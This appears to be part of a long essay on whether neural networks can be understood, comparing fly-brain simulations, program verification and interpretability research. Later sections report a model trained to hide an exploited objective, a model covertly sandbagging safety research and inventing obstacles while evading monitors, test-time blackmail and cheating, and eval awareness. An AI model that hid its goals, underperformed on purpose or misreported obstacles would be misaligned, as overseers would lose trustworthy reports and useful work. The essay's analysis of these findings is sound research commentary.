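In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) took their settings from a 2024 simulation of the fly brain by Philip Shiu and colleagues instead of training the network. The earlier simulation predicted which neurons drive feeding and grooming, and experiments confirmed most of its predictions. Minnick and colleagues used the same settings for 172,433 neurons of the brain and nerve cord and connected them to a simulated body. The simulated fly found its way around obstacles to 95 per cent of 32 odour sources.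 When they shuffled the neurons' partners but kept the number and sign of each neuron's connections, it reached only 18 per cent. The researchers had to write the rules that turn the neurons' firing into steps and turns, so not all of this behaviour comes from the wiring.

They also tested 15 pathways whose roles biologists already knew, using success criteria they had set beforehand. Seven passed, four passed with qualifications, and four failed. For example, the signal for an escape jump didn't reach its muscle because the map leaves out an electrical connection that the signal crosses in a real fly. When the researchers added the connection by hand, the signal got through. With the wiring exactly as mapped, an odour activated 68 per cent of the cells that encode smells, compared with 5 to 10 per cent in living flies.

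One successful test also gives pessimists some evidence. In real flies, a bitter taste suppresses the response to sugar. Minnick and colleagues had predicted in writing that their model would get this wrong, because most of the short routes from the bitter sensors to the feeding muscle excite it. The model got it right. They had the full wiring and a working simulation, but they couldn't predict what the simulation would do by reading the wiring. *From Prediction to Understanding* (2025) warns that brain scientists who rely on large AI models may replace one black box with another. This objection applies less to the fly simulations, because each simulated neuron stands for a real one and researchers can investigate a surprising result by changing particular connections. When Minnick and colleagues shuffled only the bitter sensors' outgoing connections, the suppression disappeared.

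### What carries over to networks

Researchers can read, copy, rerun and edit a network exactly, which no one can do with a living brain, but the fly's brain has other advantages. It has cell types that biologists can recognise by their shape and position, and without these Lappalainen and colleagues couldn't have reduced a million unknown numbers to 734. By contrast, the neurons in one layer of a transformer all apply the same function, and their order is arbitrary. Fly neurons also have relatively few connections each, and Lappalainen and colleagues found that their approach is more likely to work for sparsely connected networks. An ordinary transformer has nearly every possible connection within a layer, though developers can train sparser ones. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*, another analysis of the fly's wiring, suggests that small, nearly independent groups of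 neurons best account for the brain's activity. If experiments confirm this, biologists will be able to study the fly's brain in pieces, but that wouldn't show that artificial networks can be divided in the same way.

The history of neuroscience supports the empirical argument that popular methods can produce convincing but misleading results, even with complete data. It also counts against the idea that access to every weight gets us most of the way to understanding a network. It adds little to the arguments that networks can't be understood even in principle. Using brains as evidence also risks circularity, because Jonas and Kording cite the difficulty of understanding artificial networks as a sign that brains may be hard to understand. Pessimists about networks can't then use brains as independent support.

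Apart from the doubts about methods, the comparison best supports a limited form of the argument from complexity. Lappalainen and colleagues succeeded with a part of the brain that has one main job, and they knew what it was. A language model's training task is just as easy to state, but to predict the next word of any text, the model has to do a vast number of different jobs. Neuroscientists have had no comparable success with a whole brain that does many things at once. Lillicrap and Kording's advice to study learning instead of its results may help neuroscientists, but researchers already know the learning rule for artificial networks and still can't say what most of the resulting parts are for.

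## What does the history of large programs suggest?

Large computer programs differ from brains in that people wrote every instruction and can look any of them up. Yet in the 1970s, some computer scientists began to argue that nobody understood the largest programs any more, and others argued that nobody would ever prove one correct. These arguments are now about fifty years old, so we can compare them with what has happened since.

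### Programs without an owner

Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, argued that people can write a program that nobody understands. In a passage from *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) quoted by the blogger Natalie, he describes programming as "more often than not experimental". People try something, see what goes wrong and add a patch, and later programmers patch the patches. He feared that organisations would rely on decisions made by rules that nobody could state. People would then be unable to appeal against a decision, and nobody would dare to change the system much in case it stopped working.

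*What computers shouldn't do*, a University of St Andrews lecture slide, gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. A person can know how Deep Blue works without knowing why it made a particular move. It examined about 200 million positions a second, or about 36 billion in three minutes, and a complete record of them would be as useless as Lee's file of arithmetic for the refused bank customer.

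Weizenbaum's argument was empirical, and it had exceptions. Programs based on a strong theory were understandable despite their size. One example was DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of molecules from measurements. The programs that were hard to understand had been built by trial and error. Training a neural network is an extreme case of this method, since every step makes a tiny change that reduces the network's error, and nobody has a reason for any particular change.

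The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that the main product of programming is a theory in the programmers' heads, which lets them explain why each part is as it is and how to change it. He described a group that wanted to extend another group's compiler, a program that translates code people write into instructions a machine can run. The new group had the full program text, the documentation and the original programmers' advice, but its proposals tended to be patches that would have spoiled the design. The original programmers saw at once how to use what was already there.

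Naur argued that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up. It may still produce useful results, but nobody can respond intelligently to requests for changes. He thought nobody could rebuild the theory from documentation alone, because it depends on seeing similarities that no list of criteria can capture. A summary of *Programming as Theory Building* quotes him comparing these to the similarities between faces, tunes or the tastes of wine.

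Computers now recognise faces, so the criteria for doing so can be recorded as numbers even if nobody can put them into words. This weakens the claim that such knowledge can't be recorded at all, though it doesn't refute Naur, who was writing about what people can pass on to one another. By Naur's definition, a trained network is dead from the start, because no team ever held a theory of its parts. But that also means no theory has been lost. Part of what Naur's programmers knew was what they intended the parts of a program to do, and nobody had such intentions for most neurons.

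### Could anyone prove a program correct?

Verifying a program means proving mathematically that it meets a specification, an exact statement of what it should do. Suppose a program copies a message into a space with room for 100 letters and refuses longer messages. It keeps a counter i, which starts at 0. In each round, it writes one letter at position i and adds 1 to i, and it stops when i equals the length of the message. Before every write, i is at least 0 and less than the length. This is true before the first write, and each round keeps it true. We therefore know, without running the program, that it never writes outside its space, whatever the message.

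A real program has thousands of such places, and the proof for one often depends on the proofs for others. *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) argued that verification was therefore bound to fail. Mathematicians come to believe a theorem because many of them read its proof, retell it, generalise it and use it. Even so, it took eleven years for anyone to find the mistake in Alfred Kempe's proof that four colours are enough for any map. De Millo and colleagues argued that nobody would take the same trouble over proofs about programs, because such proofs are long, shallow and dull. They imagined a programmer who gets back a 20,000-line proof for a 300-line program, and wrote that "unless they can be read, understood, and refined, the verifications are worthless".

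De Millo and colleagues didn't expect computers to help. They called fully automated verifiers "out of the question", partly because formal proofs can be immensely long. They cited Albert Meyer's calculation that a computer able to decide every statement of up to a thousand bits in a simple logical language would have to fill the observable universe, even if its parts were the size of protons. Like the hardness theorems about circuits, this is a worst-case result, and it doesn't establish how long the proofs programmers need would be. De Millo and colleagues also expected small changes to ruin a proof, since altering one line can wreck a program. They predicted that the message from any future verifier "will never read 'VERIFIED'", and pointed out that nobody had yet verified a single working system.

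Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist who works on proofs about programs, replied in a *Letter to the Editor*. He thought the paper made excellent observations but reached some wrong conclusions, in part because it treated the most naive supporters of verification as typical. Ladkin (2019) reread the paper forty years later and wrote about it in *Fetzer*, a message to a mailing list on system safety. He found its account of how mathematicians' proofs differ from proofs about programs "pretty accurate".

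The philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection in *Program verification* (1988). He argued that one can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but that no proof can guarantee what a program will do when it runs on a computer, because that is a physical process. Fetzer concluded that a completely reliable method for guaranteeing how programs perform is "not even a theoretical possibility". Ten computer scientists wrote to the journal that it should never have published the paper.

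The loan classifier shows what Fetzer meant. We proved from its formulas that a higher income never turns an approval into a refusal. If a fault in the memory chip changes the weight on the surplus neuron from +1 to −1, the bank's computer will start refusing people because they earn more. The proof is still correct about the formulas, but it doesn't cover faults in the chip.

*The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (Paulson, 2025) describes this as a charge that verifiers commit a "category error". Programmers do assume that the compiler works, that the chip doesn't overheat, and much else. Paulson replies that somebody has to deal with each assumption, but not necessarily by proving it. For example, engineers can test chips or run the same program on several.

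### Flight software, a compiler and a kernel

The first large success came in November 2003. Astrée, a program by Patrick Cousot and colleagues in Paris, automatically proved that the main flight control software of the Airbus A340 has no run-time errors, such as dividing by zero or reading past the end of a list. The software had 132,000 lines of code, and the analysis took 80 minutes on an ordinary computer.

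Astrée calculates limits on the values of each variable in a program, as some network verifiers do for each layer. If the limits for a divisor are 2 and 9, the program can't divide by zero there. If they are −1 and 9, Astrée raises an alarm, which may be false because the true values may never include zero. The developers removed the false alarms by extending Astrée to handle the kinds of calculation that flight software uses. The software was also easier to analyse than many programs because it didn't request extra memory while running. Astrée did not prove that the software flies the aircraft well.

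CompCert, which Xavier Leroy and colleagues began to publish in 2005, is a compiler with a proof that the machine instructions it produces do what the original program does. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) counts it among the first major successes of large-scale verification because it is a realistic compiler that also makes programs faster. People wrote the proof using a proof assistant, a program that checks every step. According to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), the proof is eight times as long as the compiler.

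In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah reported that they had found more than 325 bugs in widely used compilers by testing them with random programs. They also spent about six years of computing time testing CompCert, a compiler that had been partly proved correct. The few bugs they found in it were in parts that the proof did not cover.

seL4 is a kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls what other programs can do. Its developers published a proof in 2009 that its code follows its specification. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the cost at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code. The original proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and some hand-written machine code were correct. The developers have since changed the kernel many times and updated the proof to match, which De Millo and colleagues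 had thought hopeless. But at 20 person-years each, verification was still out of the question for most software.

### A proof for every library

In October 2026, Anthropic and the start-up Theorem announced proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs use. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), the language model Claude wrote the proofs and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The libraries already had fuzz tests, small programs that feed the code random data to see whether it crashes. Anthropic and Theorem turned the expected result of each test into a statement about every possible input and had Claude prove it.

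EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that each of 239 test programs ends normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on any input under 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. The work took a few weeks.

The proofs cover only programs that do one thing at a time, contain all their own code, and run on a mathematical model of a RISC-V chip and the Linux operating system. Most people run these libraries on other chips. The proofs don't show that the libraries are free of other bugs, and Anthropic published a list of targets for which it had no proof. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) adds that the proofs don't cover hardware malfunctions, as Fetzer would have expected.

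The security firm Zellic has started work on x86, the chip design in most PCs. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports its first published proof, which follows one small program from start to finish. The routine for comparing two pieces of text has 316 instructions in the x86 version that Zellic had to handle, compared with 14 in the RISC-V setup that Anthropic and Theorem used. The proof assumes a particular model of processor and no interference from outside the program.

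### Which predictions failed?

De Millo and colleagues were right that the proofs would be long. The proof they imagined had 67 lines for every line of program, and the seL4 proof has 23. By OpenNET's figures, a program of 18,000 instructions in the 2026 project needed around 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction, and the whole project needed about 180 million lines, which nobody will ever read.

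De Millo and colleagues were wrong that somebody had to read a proof before it could be trusted. A proof checker applies a fixed set of rules to each step and rejects the proof if any step breaks them. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it doesn't matter if a language model makes things up, because the checker will reject the result and the model can try again. The checker is small enough for people to examine thoroughly, and they only have to do so once to use it for every proof. De Millo and colleagues also thought that nobody would ever write out formal proofs of most ordinary theorems. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude produced a checked proof of that theorem in 11 days. The proof is 13 million lines long.

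Their remarks about specifications have held up much better. People start with an informal idea of what a program should do, and no proof can show that the formal version captures it. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, write that now that proofs take little effort to produce, the difficulty lies in specifications and models. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wants people to say which properties of their software they have verified, rather than call it "formally verified". Keles notes that CompCert and seL4 had bugs even though many people had reviewed them and built on them. Few people will give the same attention to thousands of proofs written by AI.

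Fetzer was also right that a proof cannot give certainty about a physical machine. In 2014, researchers showed that a program could change data it had no permission to touch by repeatedly reading neighbouring rows of a memory chip until electrical charge leaked between them. A proof that assumes memory works perfectly cannot rule this out. But the same limit applies to bridges and aircraft, and people still calculate whether a bridge will stand. Proofs about programs are likewise very useful for reducing failures.

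The prediction about feasibility failed once tools improved, but the conceptual points about specifications and machines still hold. Most of the pessimism about networks is also about feasibility. It rests on how long an explanation would be or on how badly today's methods work, and De Millo and colleagues had good evidence of both sorts in 1979. This is a reason for caution about such predictions, but not a reason to expect that they will all fail. Astrée came 24 years after their paper, and the 123 libraries came 47 years after it. These successes were also narrower than the original hope of proving whole programs correct.

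### Guarantees that nobody understands

Someone who uses one of the 123 libraries can now be sure that, within the model, a certain test program won't crash, without knowing how the library works. De Millo and colleagues assumed that a guarantee and an explanation had to go together. They quoted the mathematicians who wrote as Nicolas Bourbaki, who rightly said that checking a proof step by step is not the same as understanding it, but the guarantee doesn't depend on that understanding.

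The proofs do contain facts that could help explain a program. To prove that a loop is safe, Claude had to find facts like the one about the counter i, and a programmer puzzled by a loop could look up the fact for it. But a list of 10,000 such facts might explain why a program never crashes without explaining what the program is for.

Even if people never explain a large network, they might still get some guarantees about it, like those that verification tools already provide for some image classifiers. But they would need a specification, and nobody has one for "helps with a crime". Keles describes the same problem in ordinary software. The requirements for a database can be stated mathematically, but a user interface is more like a car seat, for which there are guidelines and tastes but no formula.

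### Programs with their names removed

Programs are also easier to understand than networks for reasons that have nothing to do with proofs. Programmers name the parts, write comments, and divide the work into modules so that they can change one without thinking about the rest. They also have a purpose for nearly everything they write. The programmers who wrote the 123 libraries meant them not to crash, so in most places there was a reason why they didn't, and Claude could fix the rest. Training a network isn't designed to produce reasons like that.

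Compiled programs are a closer comparison, because a compiler removes most of this help. It might turn the loan classifier into instructions such as subtracting one number from another and replacing a negative result with zero, without the words "income" or "debt". It may also merge or rearrange steps to save time. Anyone who reads the instructions can recover the arithmetic, but to learn that the first number is an income, they have to look at how the bank uses the program.

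Security analysts work out what compiled programs do without help from the people who wrote them. The computer worm Stuxnet came to light in 2010 as compiled code, with no explanation from its makers. Analysts at the security company Symantec found that it looked for motor controllers from two particular manufacturers, running at between 807 and 1,210 hertz. It then changed the frequency to 1,410 hertz, later to 2 hertz, and then to 1,064 hertz, while hiding the change from the operators. Centrifuges that enrich uranium run in the original range, and the worm was evidently meant to damage them. Symantec needed several months and help from an outside expert on industrial networks to work this out.

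This is good evidence against the strongest reading of Naur. The analysts worked out both the mechanism and its purpose without documentation or contact with the makers. They could do this because the purpose left traces in the code, such as those frequencies, that people who knew about centrifuges could recognise.

Enthusiasts have also reconstructed whole programs. By 2020, fans of the 1996 game *Super Mario 64* had written readable code that compiles to exactly the file on the original cartridge. Their code is as faithful as an explanation of the game can be, but the identical file doesn't prove that they understood it, since a copy would pass the same test. However, the names they gave to the game's parts let other people modify it, which is Naur's own standard for understanding. The reconstruction was easier because the game's makers had not told the compiler to rearrange the code for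 speed.

In a 2022 essay, Chris Olah compared a neural network's weights to a compiled program and its activations to a computer's memory. He used the example of reverse engineering to answer the worry that a network can receive far more inputs than anyone could examine. So can an ordinary program, and reverse engineers cope by reading its code, which is finite, instead of examining every possible input. Olah argued that to do this, they have to divide the memory into variables and work out what each one stands for. A network's activations must be divided and interpreted in the same way, which is why it matters so much whether neurons, or directions, can serve as variables.

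The comparison fails at this step. A program keeps each variable at a definite address, and an instruction either uses that address or doesn't. In an ordinary network, almost every neuron in a layer has some connection to almost every neuron in the next. Reverse engineers also know that a readable version of the program once existed, and they know the patterns that the few common compilers produce, so much of their work is recognising those patterns. Researchers know much less about the patterns that training produces, although similar networks trained on modular addition do learn related methods. Stuxnet was also only about half a megabyte, while a large language model fills terabytes.

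### An experiment with three versions

Researchers could find out which of these differences matters most by implementing one task in three ways. They would write a program of moderate size, such as one that reads dates in many formats and works out the day of the week, and compile it without its variable and function names. They would translate the same program directly into the weights of a network. They would also train a network of similar size on examples of the task until it was almost always right. Separate teams would each get one version without being told the task, and would have to predict its answers to unusual inputs and the effects of changing its parts.

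If all the teams did well, the lack of an author would be a smaller obstacle than it seems. If only the team with the compiled program succeeded, the obstacle would be the form of a network, with its many small connections, and better tools for reading that form might help. If the first two teams succeeded and the third failed, the obstacle would be training. Repeating the experiment with larger programs would show whether the gap between the teams grows, which matters more for language models than the size of the gap on a task this small.

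## How much of real networks has been explained?

Even if every argument that understanding is impossible in principle fails, people might still never understand large networks. The argument that they won't is based on what researchers have achieved since about 2015, when the first popular methods for looking inside image classifiers appeared.

### The track-record argument

In their AI Frontiers commentary of May 2025, Hendrycks and Hiscott go through the methods that had raised the highest hopes:

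- Feature visualisation, introduced in 2015, alters an image until it strongly activates a chosen neuron. Some of the images seemed to show one thing, such as whiskers, but typical ones were abstract and strange, and many neurons responded to several unrelated things.
- Saliency maps highlight the parts of an input that mattered most to a decision. Researchers found that the maps barely changed when they set some of the network's layers to random values, so the maps can't have been showing what the network had learned.
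- In 2021, researchers collected the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in the language model BERT and saw a clear pattern. When they used a different collection of texts, the pattern vanished, and they called the effect an interpretability illusion.
- In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, that choose the letter of the right answer in multiple-choice questions. The explanation became less accurate when they changed the format of the questions slightly.

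The last item on the list is sparse autoencoders, which had just done worse than a simple classifier at detecting harmful requests. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns from all this work "roughly nonexistent" and advise planners to assume that mechanistic interpretability will not work out.

The failures are real, but they have different causes. The saliency maps were a bad method and would have been just as bad on a network with a simple explanation. Cammarata's later work suggests that feature visualisation had a similar defect, since it drew whiskers on almost everything. The BERT researchers had looked at too few kinds of text. Only the Chinchilla study is direct evidence that a large model is hard to explain even when researchers use reasonable methods and check their results. The list also leaves out successes such as the account of CLIP's trouble with labels.

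Hendrycks and Hiscott add that models often keep most of their behaviour when someone removes entire layers. They take this to mean that individual parts reveal little. Removing a part is therefore a poor way to find out what it does, but the part may still be understandable, just as mechanics understand both engines of an aeroplane that can fly on one.

Many researchers shared some of this gloom at the time. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* describes high spirits after early success with a 512-neuron network, then a period in 2024 and 2025 when everyone was "confused and miserable" again.

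### Tracing one answer at a time

Two months before the commentary appeared, Anthropic published the most detailed explanations of a commercial language model up to then. These were attribution graphs, which show how much each part of a network contributed to a single output.

The loan classifier's graph for an applicant with an income of 8 and a debt of 5 is small enough to describe in words. Income adds 8 to the surplus neuron and debt subtracts 5, so the neuron passes 3 to the score. Debt also gives the heavy-debt neuron a value of 2, which subtracts 4 from the score. The graph shows why the bank refused the loan. An applicant with the same income and a debt of 2 has a different graph, in which the heavy-debt neuron has no effect on the score.

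To study a language model, the researchers first trained a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It imitates the layers of neurons using millions of candidate features, only a few of which are active at once. For a given prompt, they replaced the neurons with the transcoder, added back its errors so that the output stayed the same, and held the model's attention fixed. Every remaining influence of one feature on another is then a simple multiplication, so a computer can calculate each contribution exactly. They deleted the weak connections, grouped similar features by hand, and tested the resulting explanation by changing the features in the real model.

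In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model activated features for Texas and then for Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with ones for California, it answered "Sacramento". To add 36 and 59, the model used one path to estimate the rough size of the sum and another to work out the last digit. When asked how it had got 95, it instead described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, so its own account was less informative than the graph.

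The researchers estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is a share of prompts they chose and judged themselves, though it is sometimes quoted as a share of the model that they understood. Even the successful graphs captured only part of the computation. A person needed several hours to work through a prompt of a few dozen words, and the graphs did not explain why the model's attention went to one word rather than another. A version of a smaller, 18-layer model that ran on the transcoder alone, without the corrections, chose the same next word-piece as the original only about half the time.

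The Dallas example refutes the claim that nothing in a large model has a readable explanation. It also shows how much work it takes to explain how a model processes one easy sentence, and the graph for that sentence gives only hints about what the model will do with another sentence.

### Finding a planted objective

An incomplete explanation may still be good enough to catch a dangerous behaviour. Researchers have tested this by hiding something in a model and asking others to find it.

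In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues wrote fictitious documents about 52 supposed biases in reward models, the programs that grade a language model's answers during training. One document might report that these programs prefer recipes with chocolate in them. After they trained a language model on the documents and on examples of some of the biases, it began to exploit other biases that only the documents described. They also trained it not to reveal what it was doing.

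Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only chat with it, failed. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and unusual prompts, so the experiment shows the value of access more clearly than that of interpretability. One model and four teams are too few to estimate how often an audit would succeed.

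Anthropic researchers later gave the same problem to an AI agent, which found the hidden objective in 13 per cent of its attempts. When another agent pooled the findings of many parallel investigations, the success rate rose to 42 per cent.

*AuditBench* (2026) repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to some country. An AI agent investigated them with different sets of tools. Tools that examine the inside of a model helped in some cases, but the agent did best with tools that only generate a variety of prompts, which is some evidence against the view that audits depend on understanding. Some tools revealed a behaviour when researchers tested them separately but did not help the agent, apparently because it made poor use of the evidence.

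Planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to find. Training a model on one narrow subject shifts its activations slightly in the same direction, even on unrelated text. When researchers amplified this shift in a small model trained on false facts about baking, the model put recipes into answers on other subjects. An agent that could see the effects of the shift was much better at guessing what the model had been trained on than one that could only ask the model questions. An objective that developed gradually during ordinary training, alongside thousands of other behaviours, may leave no such trace. Success in these audits is therefore weak evidence that people could find a naturally occurring problem, but failure is rather strong evidence that they couldn't.

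### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

Researchers can check the result of an audit only because someone planted the behaviour it looks for. When nobody planted the behaviour, they need another way to tell a good explanation from one that is merely plausible. The strictest measure so far is the length of a compact proof of the network's performance, because a better understanding of the network allows a shorter proof.

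Suppose a bank wants to be sure its loan classifier refuses everyone whose debt is larger than their income. If both figures are whole thousands of dollars up to $100,000, there are 5,050 possible combinations, and we could check them all. If we know that a higher income never lowers the score, we only need to check the highest income below each debt, which is 100 cases. If we also know what the two neurons do, we don't need to check any. The surplus neuron outputs zero for all these applicants and the other neuron can only lower the score, so nobody reaches the threshold of 2.

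Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using small transformers that pick out the largest of several numbers. With four numbers between 0 and 63, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The networks pay most attention to the largest number and copy it. The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies that relied on this explanation to different degrees and applied them to 151 networks. Shorter proofs did require more understanding of the mechanism, and a more faithful explanation gave a better guarantee for the same length. But shorter proofs usually guaranteed a lower accuracy.

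The main obstacle was noise in the weights. A trained network contains many small irregularities with no apparent purpose, and a proof has to allow for the possibility that their errors all add up. A hundred irregularities that each contribute an error of up to 0.01 could produce a total error of 1, although the total is typically no more than about 0.1 if they are independent. In a network with many layers, the worst-case error quickly becomes too large for the guarantee to be useful, even if the explanation is right, so failing to find a compact proof doesn't always mean that the network has not been understood.

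The Alignment Research Center's estimates of average behaviour are meant to avoid this problem by letting independent irregularities cancel out. The Center's standard is that such an estimate should be at least as accurate as running the network with the same amount of computation. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton presents this standard as a formal definition of the goal of mechanistic interpretability. In an August 2026 talk, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton called it a practical intermediate target and said it could be surprisingly hard to reach even for networks with a few hundred weights.

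*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes how the Center would like to use such estimates. Software would watch a model during training, record each piece of structure as it appears, and use these records to estimate how likely the finished model is to fail catastrophically. Developers would then train the model to lower the estimate. They would not need to have seen a catastrophic failure, which is an important advantage over testing. But if the estimate contains errors, training may exploit them and lower the estimate without lowering the risk.

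All this is still a hope. In *Returning to ARC*, the Center's executive director calls the plan to explain networks and then use the explanations to correct them "an ambitious bet". In the podcast narration of the January 2026 post announcing AlgZoo, a collection of tiny networks, the Center's researchers argue that people with ambitious aims have put too little work into fully understanding slightly complex models (LessWrong (Curated & Popular), 2026). If they are right, small networks lack complete explanations partly because people chose to study other things.

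### When AI does the interpreting

The months DeepMind spent on Chinchilla would matter less if machines could do the work. In 2023, OpenAI researchers showed GPT-4 passages that activated a neuron in the older model GPT-2 and asked it to describe the neuron. They had GPT-4 use only that description to predict the neuron's activations on other passages, and scored the description by how well the predictions matched the real activations. Only a little over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons got a description that scored at least 0.8, where 1 is perfect.

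By late 2024, the research group Transluce had automatically written descriptions for every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B. If Anyone Builds It's *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* is pessimistic about the field, but counts one of Transluce's demonstrations among the field's more amazing feats up to December 2024. The demonstration concerned a mistake chatbots often made, saying that 9.9 is less than 9.11. Transluce found that neurons for Bible verses and for dates were active when the model compared the two numbers, which makes sense because verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:9, and 11 September comes after 9 September. Switching off the Bible-verse neurons made the model more likely to compare the numbers correctly.

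In 2026 the agents began to design their own experiments. The neuron descriptions that Tigges and colleagues tested came from agents that investigate a neuron much as a person would. Tigges and colleagues also sorted each neuron's effects into "modes", according to which other parts of the network it acted with. Most neurons had one mode, but a neuron for Colorado had a rare second one for tornadoes, which an agent or a person who sampled fewer texts would have missed.

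People can't check a description of every neuron, and an AI agent that writes the descriptions might get some wrong on purpose. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its model GPT-6 Astra had underperformed on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. If models like this one explain other models, people will need tests that a dishonest explainer would fail, such as predicting the effects of interventions that somebody else chose.

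Other results from 2026 concern larger patterns of activity. In April, Anthropic researchers reported on directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to 171 words for emotions. Strengthening the direction for desperation made the model more likely to cheat on programming tasks that it couldn't solve honestly, and made an earlier version more likely to use blackmail in a test. These experiments show that a direction can change important behaviour, which is useful for prediction and control, but they don't trace the steps between desperation and cheating. In July, Anthropic described what it called the J-space, a hidden space within its models that influences their internal reasoning.

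In *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind adapted simple classifiers that read a model's activations. Earlier versions could detect attempts at misuse in short texts but often failed on very long ones. The work helped Google put such classifiers into the version of Gemini that people use. This is one of the field's clearest practical successes, and it does not depend on an explanation of how Gemini works.

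### What is still missing

In October 2026, Hilton estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports the figure, without a calculation behind it, as part of Hilton's complaint that Cammarata's essay had given the public an unrealistic picture of the field. The figure is best taken as a judgement about orders of magnitude.

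The figure of 0.01 per cent may even be too high. In a model with a trillion weights, it would mean that 100 million are understood, but the Center has not yet explained its AlgZoo network with 432 weights. The share that anyone understands is therefore close to zero by the Center's standard, and about 90 per cent by that of Cammarata, who asks whether a neuron has a recognisable main job.

Both figures could be right, because they measure different things. Cammarata's is relevant to whether researchers have usable parts to start from, and Hilton's to whether they could guarantee what the whole model will do. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has about 459,000 neurons, which form about 105 billion pairs. Someone who knew the main function of every neuron would still have to find out which pairs interact, how strongly, and what the weaker activations add.

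These percentages depend so much on the standard used that it may be more informative to look at what happens when a real problem appears. In April 2025, an update made ChatGPT flatter its users and encourage impulsive behaviour. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* points out that OpenAI had tested the model before release but learned of the problem from users, because its methods revealed little about what the update changed inside the model.

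OpenAI had more success explaining a problem researchers had discovered earlier that year, in which models trained to write insecure code sometimes became malicious on unrelated subjects. Using a sparse autoencoder, OpenAI found a direction in the model's activations that was normally active in quotations from morally dubious characters and had become stronger after the training. Strengthening it made a normal model malicious, and weakening it made the affected models behave better. Training on a few hundred harmless examples also largely fixed the problem. These findings partly explain why training on insecure code had such broad effects.

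The covert underperformance of 2026 was harder to explain. On matched programming tasks, GPT-6 Astra completed about 10 per cent of the graded items when OpenAI described the work as safety research, and about 16 per cent when it described the work as capabilities research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap. OpenAI established that the gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful answers, and that it was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. But OpenAI did not find the exact cause, and its monitors mostly missed the behaviour. Because OpenAI had the weights, the training records and more computing power than almost anyone, its failure is better evidence of the field's limits than a failure by outsiders would be. However, this was only one investigation, and the cause may still be found.

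### Pragmatic and ambitious aims

People who accept this record disagree about what researchers should do next. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and others at Google DeepMind, explains why their team has stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. They prefer to work on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and suit the skills of people who know the inside of models, and to try the simplest method first. They measure progress on tasks with a clear result, so they find out early if a method isn't helping.

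One example is a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which the model sometimes remarked that it was probably being tested, so it might have behaved well only for that reason. Anthropic researchers found directions in the model's activations connected with this suspicion and suppressed them. The model then misbehaved somewhat more often, though still not very often. The researchers got a useful answer to an urgent question without knowing how the model forms the suspicion.

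A broader argument for this approach is that if exact explanations of networks would be valuable, rough ones should already be useful, and researchers who never get any use out of rough explanations should doubt that more detail will help. This is persuasive for tasks such as detecting misuse, where a method that is right 95 per cent of the time is nearly as good as a perfect one. It is less persuasive for guarantees, where explaining 95 per cent of a network is much less than 95 per cent as useful as explaining all of it, because the dangerous behaviour could be in the part left unexplained.

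Leo Gao of OpenAI replied a few days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). Gao had said in 2024 that researchers don't understand how neural networks work, but thinks the ambitious programme is making progress, with the small circuits in weight-sparse transformers as an example. Researchers can measure whether circuits are becoming smaller and more faithful, so they can also tell if the approach is failing.

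Gao gives two main reasons to continue. The first is that knowing the mechanism would distinguish possibilities that are hard to tell apart from a model's behavior, such as whether it is honest or only pretends to be while people are watching. The second is that Gao expects real understanding to carry over to future models better than methods tuned to work on current ones. The first reason is strong, provided that researchers find the relevant mechanism in time. The second is a guess, but it has some support, since the explanation of CLIP's mistakes about labels predicted new mistakes that tests had not covered.

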